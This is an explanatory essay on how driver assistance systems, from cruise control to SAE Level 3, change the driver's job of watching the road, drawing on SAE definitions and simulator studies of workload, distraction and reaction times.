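# How driver assistance systems of increasing scope change the driver's monitoring task

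## The driving task and the systems that take over parts of it

Driver assistance systems do part of the driving while a person remains the driver. Cruise control, one of the oldest, holds a speed the driver has chosen. Newer systems also keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, steer within the lane, change lanes and, in some cars, drive through junctions. With nearly all of them, the driver must keep watching the road and brake or steer whenever the system fails to do what the traffic requires.

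A driver using cruise control on a motorway can take her foot off the accelerator, but she still steers, and she has to brake if a lorry pulls out in front of her, because cruise control will not. A driver using hands-free partial automation only watches the road while the car follows the lane, slows behind the lorry and speeds up again once it has gone. In *Levels of Automation*, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, sums up both drivers' job as "You drive, you monitor". It is not obvious that they have the same job. The second driver may have more of the first driver's task, or a different kind of task, and the answer affects how carmakers should design these systems and whom to blame when a car using one crashes.

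### What driving consists of

Researchers often divide the driving task into three levels, following the Dutch psychologist John Michon. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces the scheme to a lecture Michon gave in 1971. At the strategic level, the driver decides whether to go, when, and by which route. At the tactical level, the driver chooses manoeuvres, such as overtaking or dropping back to leave a bigger gap. At the operational level, the driver controls the car with the wheel and pedals. According to *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, a study of people who had had mild brain injuries, strategic decisions come before the driver takes the wheel, tactical decisions take seconds, and operational reactions are immediate.

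Drivers combine tasks from different levels as they drive. Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior* describes driving as a changing set of basic tasks that the driver must interleave, such as watching a traffic light while keeping the car under control. A task's level also does not determine how much thought it takes. Navigation, for example, is habitual on a daily commute but hard work in an unfamiliar town.

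Most of the industry uses SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) to describe which parts of driving a machine is doing. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued this standard, usually called J3016, in 2014. It leaves out Michon's strategic level and divides the rest, the driving task proper, into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. SAE calls monitoring and responding together "object and event detection and response".

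That last phrase covers things like pedestrians and brake lights. In a car with automation, SAE International also counts "events associated with system actions or outcomes", including errors that the system has not diagnosed. So a driver who switches on such a system also has the system to watch.

SAE then defines its levels by how the driver and the system divide the driving task. At Level 0 the driver performs all of it. At Level 1 a system takes over either steering or speed control, and at Level 2 it takes over both at once, while the driver still completes the detecting and responding. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task in set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when asked. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one car can operate at Levels 0, 1 and 2 on a single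 trip.

### From cruise control to Level 3

**Cruise control** senses only the car's own speed and adjusts the engine to hold it. It does not react to other vehicles, bends or lane markings. Chrysler introduced it on its 1958 models under the name Auto-Pilot, and some cheaper cars still have the plain version. J3016 classifies it as Level 0, although popular guides often put it at Level 1, as does *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a 2026 reference file from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. To count as driving automation under J3016, a system must do its part of the driving task on a "sustained" basis, which means that it keeps working between external events and also responds to them. Cruise control does not meet this definition because it does not respond to external events.

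Automatic emergency braking also fails this test. It responds to an imminent collision and may stop the car without the driver's help, but it performs no part of the driving task before or after that moment. SAE International excludes it from the classification, along with electronic stability control and the type of lane keeping assistance that nudges a drifting car back, reasoning that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The exclusion is not a judgement of its value. Drivers with emergency braking have, at least in principle, the same tasks as drivers without it.

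**Adaptive cruise control (ACC)** adds a forward sensor, usually radar or a camera, that measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing. The system slows the car to keep a set distance and speeds it up again when the lane clears. In 1995, Mitsubishi sold an early laser-based version in Japan that could ease off the throttle and downshift but not brake. Mercedes-Benz followed in 1999 with a radar version that could also brake. Toyota's radar cruise control is a common example today. The driver still steers and deals with everything other than the vehicle ahead, and sometimes has to deal with that vehicle too. SAE's example of supervision is a driver who notices that ACC is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes.

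**Lane centring** uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers continuously to keep the car between them. Nissan offered an early form in Japan in 2001. Like ACC, it is Level 1 when used alone, but drivers seldom use it alone because many carmakers let it run only with ACC. On many Hyundai and Kia models, however, the driver can switch on Lane Following Assist without cruise control. The driver then works the pedals, watches the road, and also has to notice when worn paint or a confusing junction makes the system steer wrongly.

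**Partial automation (Level 2)** combines steering and speed control. Japanese carmakers sold limited versions in the early 2000s, and the combination spread after Mercedes-Benz put it in the S-Class in 2013 and Tesla released Autopilot in 2015. Many ordinary family cars now have it. Toyota, for example, pairs its radar cruise control with a lane-centring function. As long as all goes well, the driver doesn't have to steer or use the pedals. But SAE International specifies that a Level 2 feature has only limited detection, so the driver must detect and respond to events that the feature cannot.

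**Hands-free partial automation** also lets the driver let go of the wheel. General Motors introduced it in 2017 with Super Cruise, which worked only on motorways that the company had mapped in advance and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Ford's BlueCruise is a current example, already in use in Greece according to Autotypos' Greek motoring guide *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), China prohibits hands-free driving, the United States has never formally prohibited it, and newer United Nations rules allow it on motorways. Kommersant labels Level 1 "hands on" and Level 2 "hands off", which is misleading because SAE's definition of Level 2 does not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and many Level 2 systems require them to be.

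**Supervised systems that change lanes or drive through towns** are the broadest that still need a driver's constant attention. Tesla began offering motorway lane changes as part of route-following in 2018, and in October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a test version of software for city streets. It has sold the successor as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) since 2024. The system uses cameras around the car to detect traffic, lights and road layout, and it steers, brakes, picks lanes and turns at junctions. The driver has to notice any error and correct it in time.

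These systems don't fit neatly into SAE's levels. SAE describes Level 2 as automation of the innermost, operational loop of driving, but choosing when to overtake or how to cross a junction is tactical work. The systems are still Level 2 because the levels set minimum capabilities and the driver still has to supervise. The industry now calls them "Level 2+" or "L2++", as S&P Global does, although SAE rules out fractional or qualified levels. SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, not by testing what the car can do. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver constantly supervising it is therefore Level 4, while a customer's car that crosses a city without a single intervention is Level 2, even though the two drivers may be doing very similar work.

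**Conditional automation (Level 3)** is the first level at which the person may stop watching the road. According to Kommersant, Honda was the first to sell such a car, in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz followed later. The system must detect and respond to everything within its set conditions. It must also detect when those conditions are about to end and request that the person take over, leaving enough time to respond appropriately. The person has to be receptive to the request, which SAE distinguishes from monitoring, just as someone can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. The person must not sleep, and is expected to react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

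Level 3 has not replaced lower-level systems. The German versions need lidar (a laser scanner), radar, cameras and powerful computers, and cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz has since raised the limit of its Drive Pilot, the best-known current example, to 95 km/h. But in April 2026 S&P Global reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. China is still preparing for such cars; Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* reports a national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 that takes effect in July 2027. For now, though, the carmakers that went furthest towards letting drivers look away are concentrating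 on systems that drivers have to supervise.

| System | SAE level | Who steers | Who controls speed | Who detects hazards | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0 | Driver | System holds a set speed; driver does the rest | Driver | Driver |
| ACC | 1 | Driver | System | Driver; system tracks the vehicle ahead | Driver |
| Lane centring alone | 1 | System | Driver | Driver; system tracks the lane | Driver |
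| ACC with lane centring | 2 | System | System | Driver, with limited detection by the system | Driver |
| Hands-free | 2 | System | System | Driver, with limited detection by the system | Driver |
| Lane changes and town driving | 2 | System | System | Driver, with wider detection by the system | Driver |
| Conditional automation | 3 | System | System | System | Driver, when asked |

### One duty for two levels

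Few drivers will ever read J3016, but they may see the one-page chart that SAE International bases on it. SAE first produced the chart in 2016 and announced a version for consumers in *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). *Autonomous Vehicles*, a recent handout from the American public-education campaign PAVE, reproduces the chart. It has the same instruction for Levels 1 and 2: "You must constantly supervise these support features". The descriptions of the two levels differ by one word in capitals: Level 1 features support steering OR braking and acceleration, while Level 2 features support steering AND braking and acceleration.

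SAE International's full standard lists four duties for the Level 1 driver and repeats them almost word for word for the Level 2 driver. The driver performs the remainder of the driving task, supervises the system and intervenes as necessary, decides when to switch it on or off, and takes back the entire task immediately whenever required. But the remainder differs between the levels. With ACC, a Level 1 system, it includes all of the steering, which keeps the driver's eyes and hands constantly at work. A Level 2 system handles both steering and speed control, so the driver only has to detect and respond to objects and events, and on long stretches of motorway there may be nothing that calls for a response.

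The chart doesn't show this because it records duties. SAE defines a role as what a person is expected to do, given the system's design, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using ACC therefore "still has the role of driver". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. This is a sensible way to tell people what they are responsible for, but it treats everything below Level 3 as the same activity, however much or little the driver has to do. The chart therefore can't show whether watching a car that steers itself is harder than watching one that only keeps its distance, or requires different abilities.

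J3016 contains one hint that SAE International suspected a difference between Level 1 and Levels 2 and 3. A note describes checks on driver attentiveness as useful mainly at the two higher levels, since evidence from the field had not shown significant misuse of Level 1 features. The note names no studies, and it covers only misuse, not what the task demands of a driver who is trying to do it properly.

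## What cruise control leaves the driver to do

A driver with no assistance seldom has to remind herself to watch the road. She has to look to steer, and while looking she also sees brake lights, a cyclist, or a van drifting towards her lane. Her monitoring is a by-product of controlling the car. A system that takes over some of that control may also remove a reason to look, even though her duty to look stays the same.

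Steering is the strongest reason that drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) must keep watching the road. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) cite an older finding that drivers who steer by hand must look at the road and correct the wheel at least every three seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 92 metres in that time. Because a driver using ACC still steers, De Winter and colleagues conclude that she has little opportunity to look at anything else.

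A driver who controls her own speed and following distance glances at the speedometer and keeps judging the gap to the car ahead. Cruise control removes most of the need to check the speedometer, and adaptive cruise control (ACC) removes much of the need to judge the gap. The driver still has to steer with either system, but steering guarantees only that her eyes return to the road. She can follow the lane markings well while thinking about something else and fail to register that the car in front has slowed.

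### A lorry 100 metres ahead

With cruise control on, the driver still steers, brakes, watches the gap to the vehicle in front, and decides what speed suits the road. The last task is easy to overlook, but it matters because a system set to 110 km/h will hold that speed even into fog or a tight bend.

Suppose the driver has set cruise control to 110 km/h and comes up behind a lorry doing 90 km/h, 100 metres ahead. The car closes on the lorry at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and will hit it in 18 seconds if nobody acts. To follow two seconds behind the lorry, she needs a gap of 50 metres, and braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes up about 8 metres more of the gap before the speeds match. She therefore has to start slowing within about seven and a half seconds.

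With cruise control, the driver has to slow down or change lanes herself whenever she catches up with another vehicle. If that happens every two minutes, she can't safely go long without checking the gap ahead.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) normally responds to a lorry ahead without the driver touching a pedal. If it handles 99 out of 100 such encounters, and the driver has one every two minutes, she has to step in about once every three hours and twenty minutes. These rates are made up for illustration, but with any useful ACC, the driver will rarely have to do what was once routine.

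ACC also changes her work between interventions. Instead of deciding when to brake, as she does with cruise control, she has to judge whether the car will brake and whether it will brake hard enough. *Effects of intelligent cruise control on driving behaviour*, an early simulator study from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes systems that could manage only moderate deceleration and left hard braking to the driver. If the lorry in the example is stationary, at the tail of a queue, the car closes at 30.6 metres per second and reaches it in 3.3 seconds. A system that can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared would need 156 metres to stop. Emergency braking by the driver, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 58 metres, but she has to begin within about 1.4 seconds, including any time she spends waiting to see whether ACC will cope.

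The driver also has to know what the sensor can miss. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018), adaptive cruise control (ACC) may not detect a small motorbike, may track a car in another lane on a curve, and may lose the vehicle ahead on a hill or a bend. When it detects no vehicle, it reverts to plain cruise control, and the car can accelerate towards the set speed while the slower vehicle is still there. The driver therefore has to know which of the two modes is running. Stanton and Young (2006), in *Automatic Intelligent Cruise Control*, argue that this extra mode changes the driver's cognitive tasks. When NHTSA tested early buyers of ACC in a simulator, only two understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

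The driver's role begins to change before any system steers the car. A driver using cruise control takes over speed control whenever traffic gets in the way, while a driver using adaptive cruise control (ACC) mostly checks how the car controls its speed.

### Is holding a speed harmless?

Plain cruise control seems only to rest the driver's right foot. Young and Stanton (2004) take roughly this view in *Taking the load off*, arguing that holding a constant speed requires so little information processing that automating it frees no mental capacity, at least for experienced drivers.

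One of their experiments supports their view. Twelve drivers followed a car along a straight simulated road for ten minutes at a time, with ACC and without it. The car in front kept to a steady 112 km/h, so ACC did little more than ordinary cruise control would. The drivers also worked on a visual task whenever they felt they had time, and their number of correct answers measured their spare attention. They scored no better with ACC than without it, although they rated driving with ACC as less demanding.

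But ten minutes is not a long drive, and a driver can have plenty of attention to spare and still be half asleep.

Researchers at the University of Strasbourg, led by André Dufour, had ninety people drive 120 km of simulated motorway with conventional cruise control, with a speed limiter, and with neither. The Fondation VINCI Autoroutes, a French motorway operator's foundation, funded the study and described it in its *Rapport d'activité 2013*. The route included a toll plaza, an accident, roadworks and a speed camera. With cruise control, drivers took about a second longer to react when traffic suddenly slowed, which the foundation equates to 40 metres of extra travel at 130 km/h. After an hour, they had 25% more episodes of drowsiness than without assistance. They also stayed in the overtaking lane longer and kept smaller gaps when they overtook.

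The delay in braking grew along the route. The Associated Press reported in *Study: Cruise control reduces speeding* that by the end of the trip, drivers using cruise control were braking 85 metres further on. The drivers rated themselves significantly less alert after just 30 minutes, with the largest drop among those aged 18 to 30, and recordings of brain activity and eye movements showed a similar decline.

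A speed limiter stops the car from exceeding a chosen speed, but unlike cruise control, it still requires the driver to keep a foot on the accelerator. Drowsiness rose by 16% with the limiter and 25% with cruise control, as one would expect if having less to do makes people sleepier. Dufour's explanation is that drivers using cruise control move less and check their speed less often, which would mean that checking the speedometer helps keep them alert.

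These figures have limitations. The foundation gives its percentages without margins of error. The slides for Dufour's *Driving assistance technologies and vigilance* list 270 participants, but probably count 90 people three times each. People may also fall asleep more readily in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, than on a real motorway. Dufour does not want to ban cruise control, because it helps drivers keep to the speed limit. He recommends leaving it off in heavy traffic and taking breaks sooner when the road is quiet.

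*The Influence of Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control on Driving Behaviour* (Vollrath, Schleicher and Gelau, 2011) describes a smaller experiment at the German Aerospace Center, in which 22 people drove simulated routes with cruise control, with ACC and with neither. The results were again mixed, as both systems reduced speeding but delayed drivers' reactions in critical situations such as a narrow curve or a fog bank. A news summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times*, reports a delay of around five seconds when drivers had to slow for obstacles such as sharp curves.

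Five seconds is far too long for an ordinary reaction time. More likely, these drivers saw the bend coming but left the system on for longer than they would have kept pressing the accelerator themselves. They were slow to decide that the road required a lower speed, which is the one part of speed control that neither system does for them. Distraction doesn't seem to explain the delay, since Vollrath and colleagues found no sign that drivers using either system shifted more attention to a secondary task.

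These findings make it hard to keep calling speed holding harmless. Young and Stanton are probably right that it frees little attention, but the Strasbourg drivers still lost alertness, and the German drivers slowed down late. These are simulator results from modest samples, and lower speeds may well offset some of the harm. The findings still allow the narrower claim that cruise control does an experienced driver very little harm on short stretches in light traffic.

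### Where the spare attention goes

ACC frees attention when the traffic changes speed. In Young and Stanton's second experiment, twelve drivers followed a car that braked without warning every 14 to 54 seconds, slowing from 112 km/h to about 48 km/h before accelerating again. This time drivers got more answers right on the visual task with ACC on. ACC also kept a steadier gap than drivers controlling their own speed, who hung back so that they didn't have to copy every change the car in front made. Young and Stanton also tested automatic steering, which freed attention in both experiments.

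ACC therefore relieves the driver in variable traffic, where she would otherwise watch the gap most closely. How she uses the freed attention matters a lot. The drivers in this experiment steered no better with ACC than without it.

On average, adaptive cruise control (ACC) reduces the driver's workload only slightly. Across the studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the scale without assistance and 38.6% with ACC. They also completed about 12% more tasks on an in-car display when ACC was on. This modest gain fits the idea that drivers must keep looking back at the road to steer. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two later simulator experiments in which drivers were more frustrated with automated speed control than with controlling speed themselves.

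The 2014 review also found that ACC can improve or reduce a driver's awareness of her surroundings. Drivers who were told or motivated to look for objects around them could notice more with ACC than without it, while those who took up something unrelated to driving noticed less.

In a test-track experiment with a real car, eighteen experienced drivers followed a lead vehicle in three conditions: keeping their own distance, which averaged two seconds, and using adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. With ACC, they found more items per minute on a secondary task, but they responded more slowly on a task that tested hazard detection, and their position in the lane varied more. All three effects were stronger in drivers who scored high on a scale of sensation seeking.

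The test-track results show that a driver with something else to do may give it the attention that ACC frees, and that hazard detection can suffer even though she is still steering. This does not establish that ACC makes people look for distractions, because the researchers supplied the secondary task on the test track, and Vollrath and colleagues saw no shift toward distractions.

Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) asked in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* whether distraction makes drivers use ACC more. Their 29 participants each completed six simulated drives of about eight minutes and could switch ACC on or off as they liked. In half of the drives, a voice gave them sums to solve, such as 83 + 42. The sums made no significant difference to how long they used ACC, but traffic did, with ACC on for about 52.5% of their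 moving time on the quietest roads and 42.5% on busy roads with roadworks.

Many drivers said that they avoided adaptive cruise control in town or where they expected to brake often. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that they think about whether the system suits the conditions. Choosing when to use a system is part of supervising it, and these drivers kept making that choice while partly distracted.

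Halin and colleagues also found steadier lane keeping with ACC on, the opposite of the test-track result. But their participants chose when to use it, and probably chose the easier stretches. The simulated ACC also slowed for curves by itself. The experiment didn't test how drivers respond to a hazard, so it can't show whether those doing sums would have noticed one.

### When the car does not slow down

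Stanton and colleagues (1997) ran one of the first experiments on what happens when adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails. A third of their drivers did not take back control of the simulated car in time to avoid a collision. The researchers also reported that ACC had lowered mental workload, and linked the two results.

Young and Stanton, who had both worked on that experiment, later found a flaw in it. Every participant drove first without assistance, then with ACC, and then with the ACC that failed. Each drive lasted only two minutes, and participants may simply have been getting better at the secondary task that measured their workload. This weakens the explanation for the crashes. The crashes still happened, but participants faced no comparable emergency when driving unassisted, so nobody can say how many of them would have crashed without ACC.

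The test-track experiment also included a simulated ACC failure. All the drivers said they relied on the system to keep a safe distance. Their trust in it rose with use and did not fall after the failure. Drivers who tended to see events as outside their control intervened more slowly than the rest.

Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, report a "striking increase in reaction times" when drivers had to brake under automation. But they compared their results with data from earlier studies of manual driving, so differences between the experiments may account for some of the increase.

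Some evidence is more favorable to ACC. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008), in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, tested 60 drivers in situations where the vehicle ahead braked. ACC handled all but the two most severe braking events, and in those two the drivers were no less safe with ACC than without it. Among the early buyers NHTSA studied, only one failed to respond to the system's alerts when a critical event exceeded the limits of ACC.

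The difference may come from what the driver had to notice. Violent braking and alerts are conspicuous, but an ACC that continues at the set speed gives the driver far fewer cues, because for the first second or two the car behaves exactly as it did when nothing was wrong.

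## What changes when the car steers as well

If adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to slow for a queue, the driver has a fair chance of noticing because she keeps looking at the road to steer. When the car steers as well, she can look away for twenty seconds without leaving her lane.

The argument that her job changes in kind at this point goes like this:

1. Steering requires frequent looks at the road ahead.
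2. A driver who steers therefore keeps sampling the road, whether or not she is motivated to watch it.
3. Automating steering and speed together removes the last control task that forces her to look.
4. She must still detect hazards and respond to them.
5. So watching the road, which used to come with the driving, becomes a task in itself.

In their 2014 review of the experiments, De Winter and colleagues similarly judged driving with both functions automated to be "markedly different" from driving with ACC, because only the first lets drivers turn their attention to something else.

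The four premises don't settle whether automatic steering changes the driver's task in kind or just gives her less to do. If she just has less to do, automatic steering should add a little more spare attention and a little more distraction, as ACC does. If the task changes in kind, both should jump when the last control task goes, and how well she watches should depend much more on whether she wants to.

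### How long a driver can go without looking

Researchers measure the demands of steering with *time to line crossing*, which Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) developed. It is the time a car would take to reach either edge of its lane if the driver kept the steering unchanged.

On a straight road, a car pointing slightly off course reaches the line after roughly *d* / (*v* sin *θ*) seconds, where *d* is the distance to the line, *v* the speed and *θ* the heading error. A car travelling at 112 km/h (70 mph), or 31.3 metres per second, might have 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it points half a degree off course, it drifts sideways at 0.27 metres per second and reaches the line in about 3.3 seconds. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real cars seldom drift in a straight line. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing (TLC)* reports that dividing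 distance by sideways speed gives poor estimates of the shortest times in normal driving.

Drivers seem to keep a margin of about this size. Van Winsum and Godthelp (1996), in *Speed choice and steering behavior in curve driving*, had people drive through simulated bends of different radii. They took the tighter bends more slowly, and people who steered less accurately slowed down more, so the time they would take to reach the inner line stayed about the same. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, report that the minimum time in that experiment was typically 2.5 to 2.9 seconds.

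Blocking drivers' view is a more direct way to find out how often they need to look. John Senders, a pioneer of research on visual attention, did this on an American-style highway and a racetrack in the 1960s. As de Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022) recount in *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, he blocked drivers' view for between one and nine seconds at a time and measured how fast they were willing to drive. He also fixed the speed and let them choose how long to drive without seeing the road.

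Godthelp (1984), in *Studies on human vehicle control*, ran a similar test that comes close to isolating steering. Six men drove along a straight, unused motorway wearing a visor that blocked their view. When they felt they needed to see, they pressed the horn lever for a half-second look. There was no traffic, and a unit in the car could hold the speed, so they needed their eyes for little except staying in the lane. At 120 km/h, they typically went 2.4 seconds between looks, covering nearly 80 metres. At 20 km/h, they went 5.3 seconds. At every speed, they looked again after about 40% of the time the car would have taken to cross a line.

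The rule that a driver must look at the road at least every three seconds, which de Winter and colleagues use in their review, comes from Godthelp's work. "Must" is a little strong, because when Godthelp's drivers asked for a look at 120 km/h, they typically still had 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the line. When he told them to ignore steering errors for as long as they comfortably could, they waited until the car was about 1.3 seconds from it. He also tested only six young men on an empty road, which is too little to settle an exact figure. But the argument only requires that a driver who steers at motorway speed can't look away for long, which seems a safe conclusion.

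### Three drives with a DVD player

Carsten and colleagues tested what drivers do when they no longer have to steer. They studied 49 people, mostly middle-aged men who drove a lot, in the University of Leeds simulator. The simulator is a Jaguar inside a dome that moves to imitate the forces of driving. Each person drove the same motorway three times, for about 45 minutes each. The first drive had no assistance. On the second, 25 people had ACC and 24 had automatic steering. On the third, everybody had both.

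The drivers decided for themselves whether to watch a DVD, read a magazine, do a crossword, eat, put on makeup, play air guitar or do none of these things. In most experiments on spare attention, the researcher assigns the driver a second task, which shows what she could do rather than what she would choose to do.

| What the researchers measured | Group | No assistance | One system | Both systems |
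|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive with a DVD running | ACC first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| | Steering first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |
| Times drivers ate something | ACC first | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| | Steering first | 3 | 22 | 33 |
| Heart rate, beats per minute | ACC first | 83.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| | Steering first | 81.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |

Automatic steering raised DVD use from 1.6% to 18% of the drive, while ACC made almost no difference. Both groups looked at the road ahead less with one system than with none, and least with two. Carsten and colleagues concluded that driving with automatic steering was in some respects more like full automation, while driving with ACC was more like driving without assistance.

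Their explanation is based on when a driver needs information. On a clear motorway, she can correct her speed after it has drifted, but to steer well she has to read the road ahead and turn the wheel in anticipation. With automatic steering, she only has to check for a vehicle close in front, and if there isn't one, she may feel free to look elsewhere for the next few seconds.

Steering keeps drivers' eyes on the road more than speed control does. The older literature on driving would not suggest this, because it mostly treats the two as equivalent parts of the same job. In an American analysis from 1970, experts rated how critical each subtask was on a scale from −20 to +20. They rated keeping a safe distance as high as +16 but ordinary lane keeping only +5, so they considered the task that demands less visual attention more important for safety.

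The experiment's important comparison, between the two groups on the second drive, was not statistically significant for either gaze or DVD use (p = 0.09 for each). DVD use rose significantly in the steering group and not in the ACC group, but that doesn't establish that the two changes differ.

All the drivers also went through the conditions in the same order, from no assistance to full assistance. They may have watched more DVDs on the third drive because they had already driven the road twice. The order could also have affected heart rate, which tends to fall as people get used to an experiment. A measure of eye closure gave no consistent sign that drivers were getting more tired. The fixed order affects the comparison between ACC and automatic steering less, because both groups used their first system on the second drive.

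The researchers asked the drivers to take the care they would take on a real road, but also told them that the systems were 100% reliable. A driver who believed that had little reason to supervise the systems. Usually no vehicle was directly ahead, so the steering group seldom had to judge a gap. They might not have watched the DVD in heavy traffic.

The evidence that automatic steering resembles full automation is weaker than the evidence that it differs from ACC. Among the drivers who never switched on a DVD, those in the steering group looked at the road about as much with automatic steering alone as with both systems. But the reported statistics imply that this comparison included only five people. In the steering group as a whole, DVD use more than doubled when the car also controlled speed. If having to steer were the only thing holding drivers' attention, adding ACC should have changed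 very little.

Two test-track studies in de Winter and colleagues' 2014 review suggest that the DVD result is not just a product of simulators or of promises about reliability. In one, ten of twelve drivers reached into the back of the car when it handled both steering and speed, and six sent texts or emails. With ACC alone, one or two of twelve did such things, although their drives were about half as long. In the other study, eight of thirty people fell asleep even though researchers had warned them that the steering might fail and that they would have to step in.

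### A jump in spare attention

The same review gives the best overall comparison of how demanding the different kinds of driving are. ACC lowered drivers' average workload rating only modestly, from 43.5% to 38.6% of the scale, while automating steering as well lowered it much further, to 22.7%.

The gap was wider for tasks on a display inside the car. Drivers with both steering and speed automated completed 261% as many tasks as they did without assistance, compared with 112% with ACC alone, which is the jump expected from the argument. These averages come from twelve studies, and all nine that tested the combination found an increase.

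The 22.7% may well understate the workload of someone conscientiously supervising a Level 2 system, because De Winter and colleagues counted any system that both steered and controlled speed, including some that did not require the driver to supervise. Most of the studies also took place in simulators, and the most common workload questionnaire asks about physical effort, which is bound to fall when the driver doesn't have to turn the wheel or press the pedals.

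The large gains came from second tasks that drivers had to look at. When the second task required only listening and speaking, such as playing Twenty Questions or adding up the lengths of traffic jams reported on the radio, neither ACC nor the combination made a significant difference. There were few such experiments, and they were probably too small to detect modest effects, but the pattern is what one would expect if automatic steering mainly frees the driver's eyes.

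Drivers can use that freedom to watch the road better. In one study, twelve people told to spot as many objects as possible found 47% of them while riding in an automated military convoy and 39% when driving themselves. But in a simulator study, people who had to do visual tasks inside the car noticed only 63% of the sheep, police cars and other things that suddenly appeared at the roadside, compared with 77% when driving without automation. De Winter and colleagues call what the attentive drivers gained "super situation awareness".

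Those two results fit the second prediction, that how well a driver watches will depend more on her motivation once she has nothing to control. Steering keeps a driver from studying the verge for long, but it also keeps her from reading a magazine for long. The samples were tiny, though. The review also found a milder version of the same split with ACC, so motivation matters even before the car takes over the steering, but it probably matters a good deal more afterwards.

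### Which function, or how many?

Perhaps the effect on drivers depends on whether steering is automated rather than on how many functions are. The SAE levels would then divide systems in the wrong place. Lane centring on its own is Level 1, like ACC, yet the drivers in Carsten and colleagues' study treated the two differently.

Young and Stanton compared all four possibilities in two workload experiments published in 2004. Their overall workload scores, which de Winter and colleagues quote in their 2016 paper, were 57% for driving without assistance, 44% with ACC, 41% with automatic steering and 12% with both. On these ratings, ACC alone lowers workload by 13 points and automatic steering alone by 16, so it hardly matters which function the car takes over first. Using both lowers workload by 45 points, compared with the 29 points expected if the two effects simply added up.

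So the combination has an effect that neither system has alone. A plausible reason is that each system by itself leaves the driver a task that needs regular input. With ACC she steers, and with automatic steering she works the pedals and watches her speed. She can do nothing for minutes at a time only when both are running. This favours the wording of the third premise, which is about losing the *last* control task, over the simpler idea that everything depends on steering.

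Steering plays a bigger part in Young and Stanton's later measurements of spare visual attention. In a study published in 2007, 114 drivers did the same kind of visual task as in the 2004 experiments. They averaged 143 correct answers with automatic steering and 85 with ACC. With both systems on, the averages for the four groups of drivers ranged from 176 to 214. Automatic steering lets drivers look away from the road for much longer than ACC does, though they may find the two systems about equally restful.

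The equipment is one reason to discount the size of that gap. Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, had already reported that automation reduced workload in the Southampton simulator, which didn't move. Carsten and colleagues point out that steering takes more visual effort when a driver can't feel the car turning, so automatic steering relieves the driver more in that kind of simulator than on the road. The Leeds simulator did move, and its drivers still responded more to automatic steering than to ACC, though the difference wasn't significant.

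The results suggest that automating steering reduces how much the driving task keeps drivers' eyes on the road, and that automating speed as well removes most of the remaining effect. Lane centring often works only together with ACC, so many drivers start using automated steering and speed control at the same time. For them, the SAE boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is in about the right place. It fits less well for drivers who use lane centring alone.

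Evidence from emergencies is mixed. In a simulator study included in de Winter and colleagues' review, the vehicle ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning. Among drivers with both functions automated, 43% responded too late to avoid a collision, compared with 22% of those with ACC alone. But in an earlier experiment by Young, 27 of 44 drivers responded when ACC failed and 25 of 44 when the combined system failed, which is no real difference. This suggests that losing the steering task does not always make drivers much worse at stepping in.

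### Looking at the road without watching it

The second premise is that a driver who steers keeps glancing at the road, but she may still miss information she needs. Drivers in Godthelp's study stayed in their lane with half-second glances, which may be too short for a driver to notice that a van two vehicles ahead has started to brake.

Drivers using ACC sometimes respond late even while steering and watching the road. In one simulator study in the 2014 review, they took 3.2 seconds to brake when another vehicle cut in, compared with 1.3 seconds for drivers without assistance. Some of them were probably waiting to see whether ACC would brake. Steering doesn't reliably prevent distraction either. A European trial on real roads found ACC drivers about three times as likely to be doing something else, such as reading a map, while an American trial with 66 drivers found no difference.

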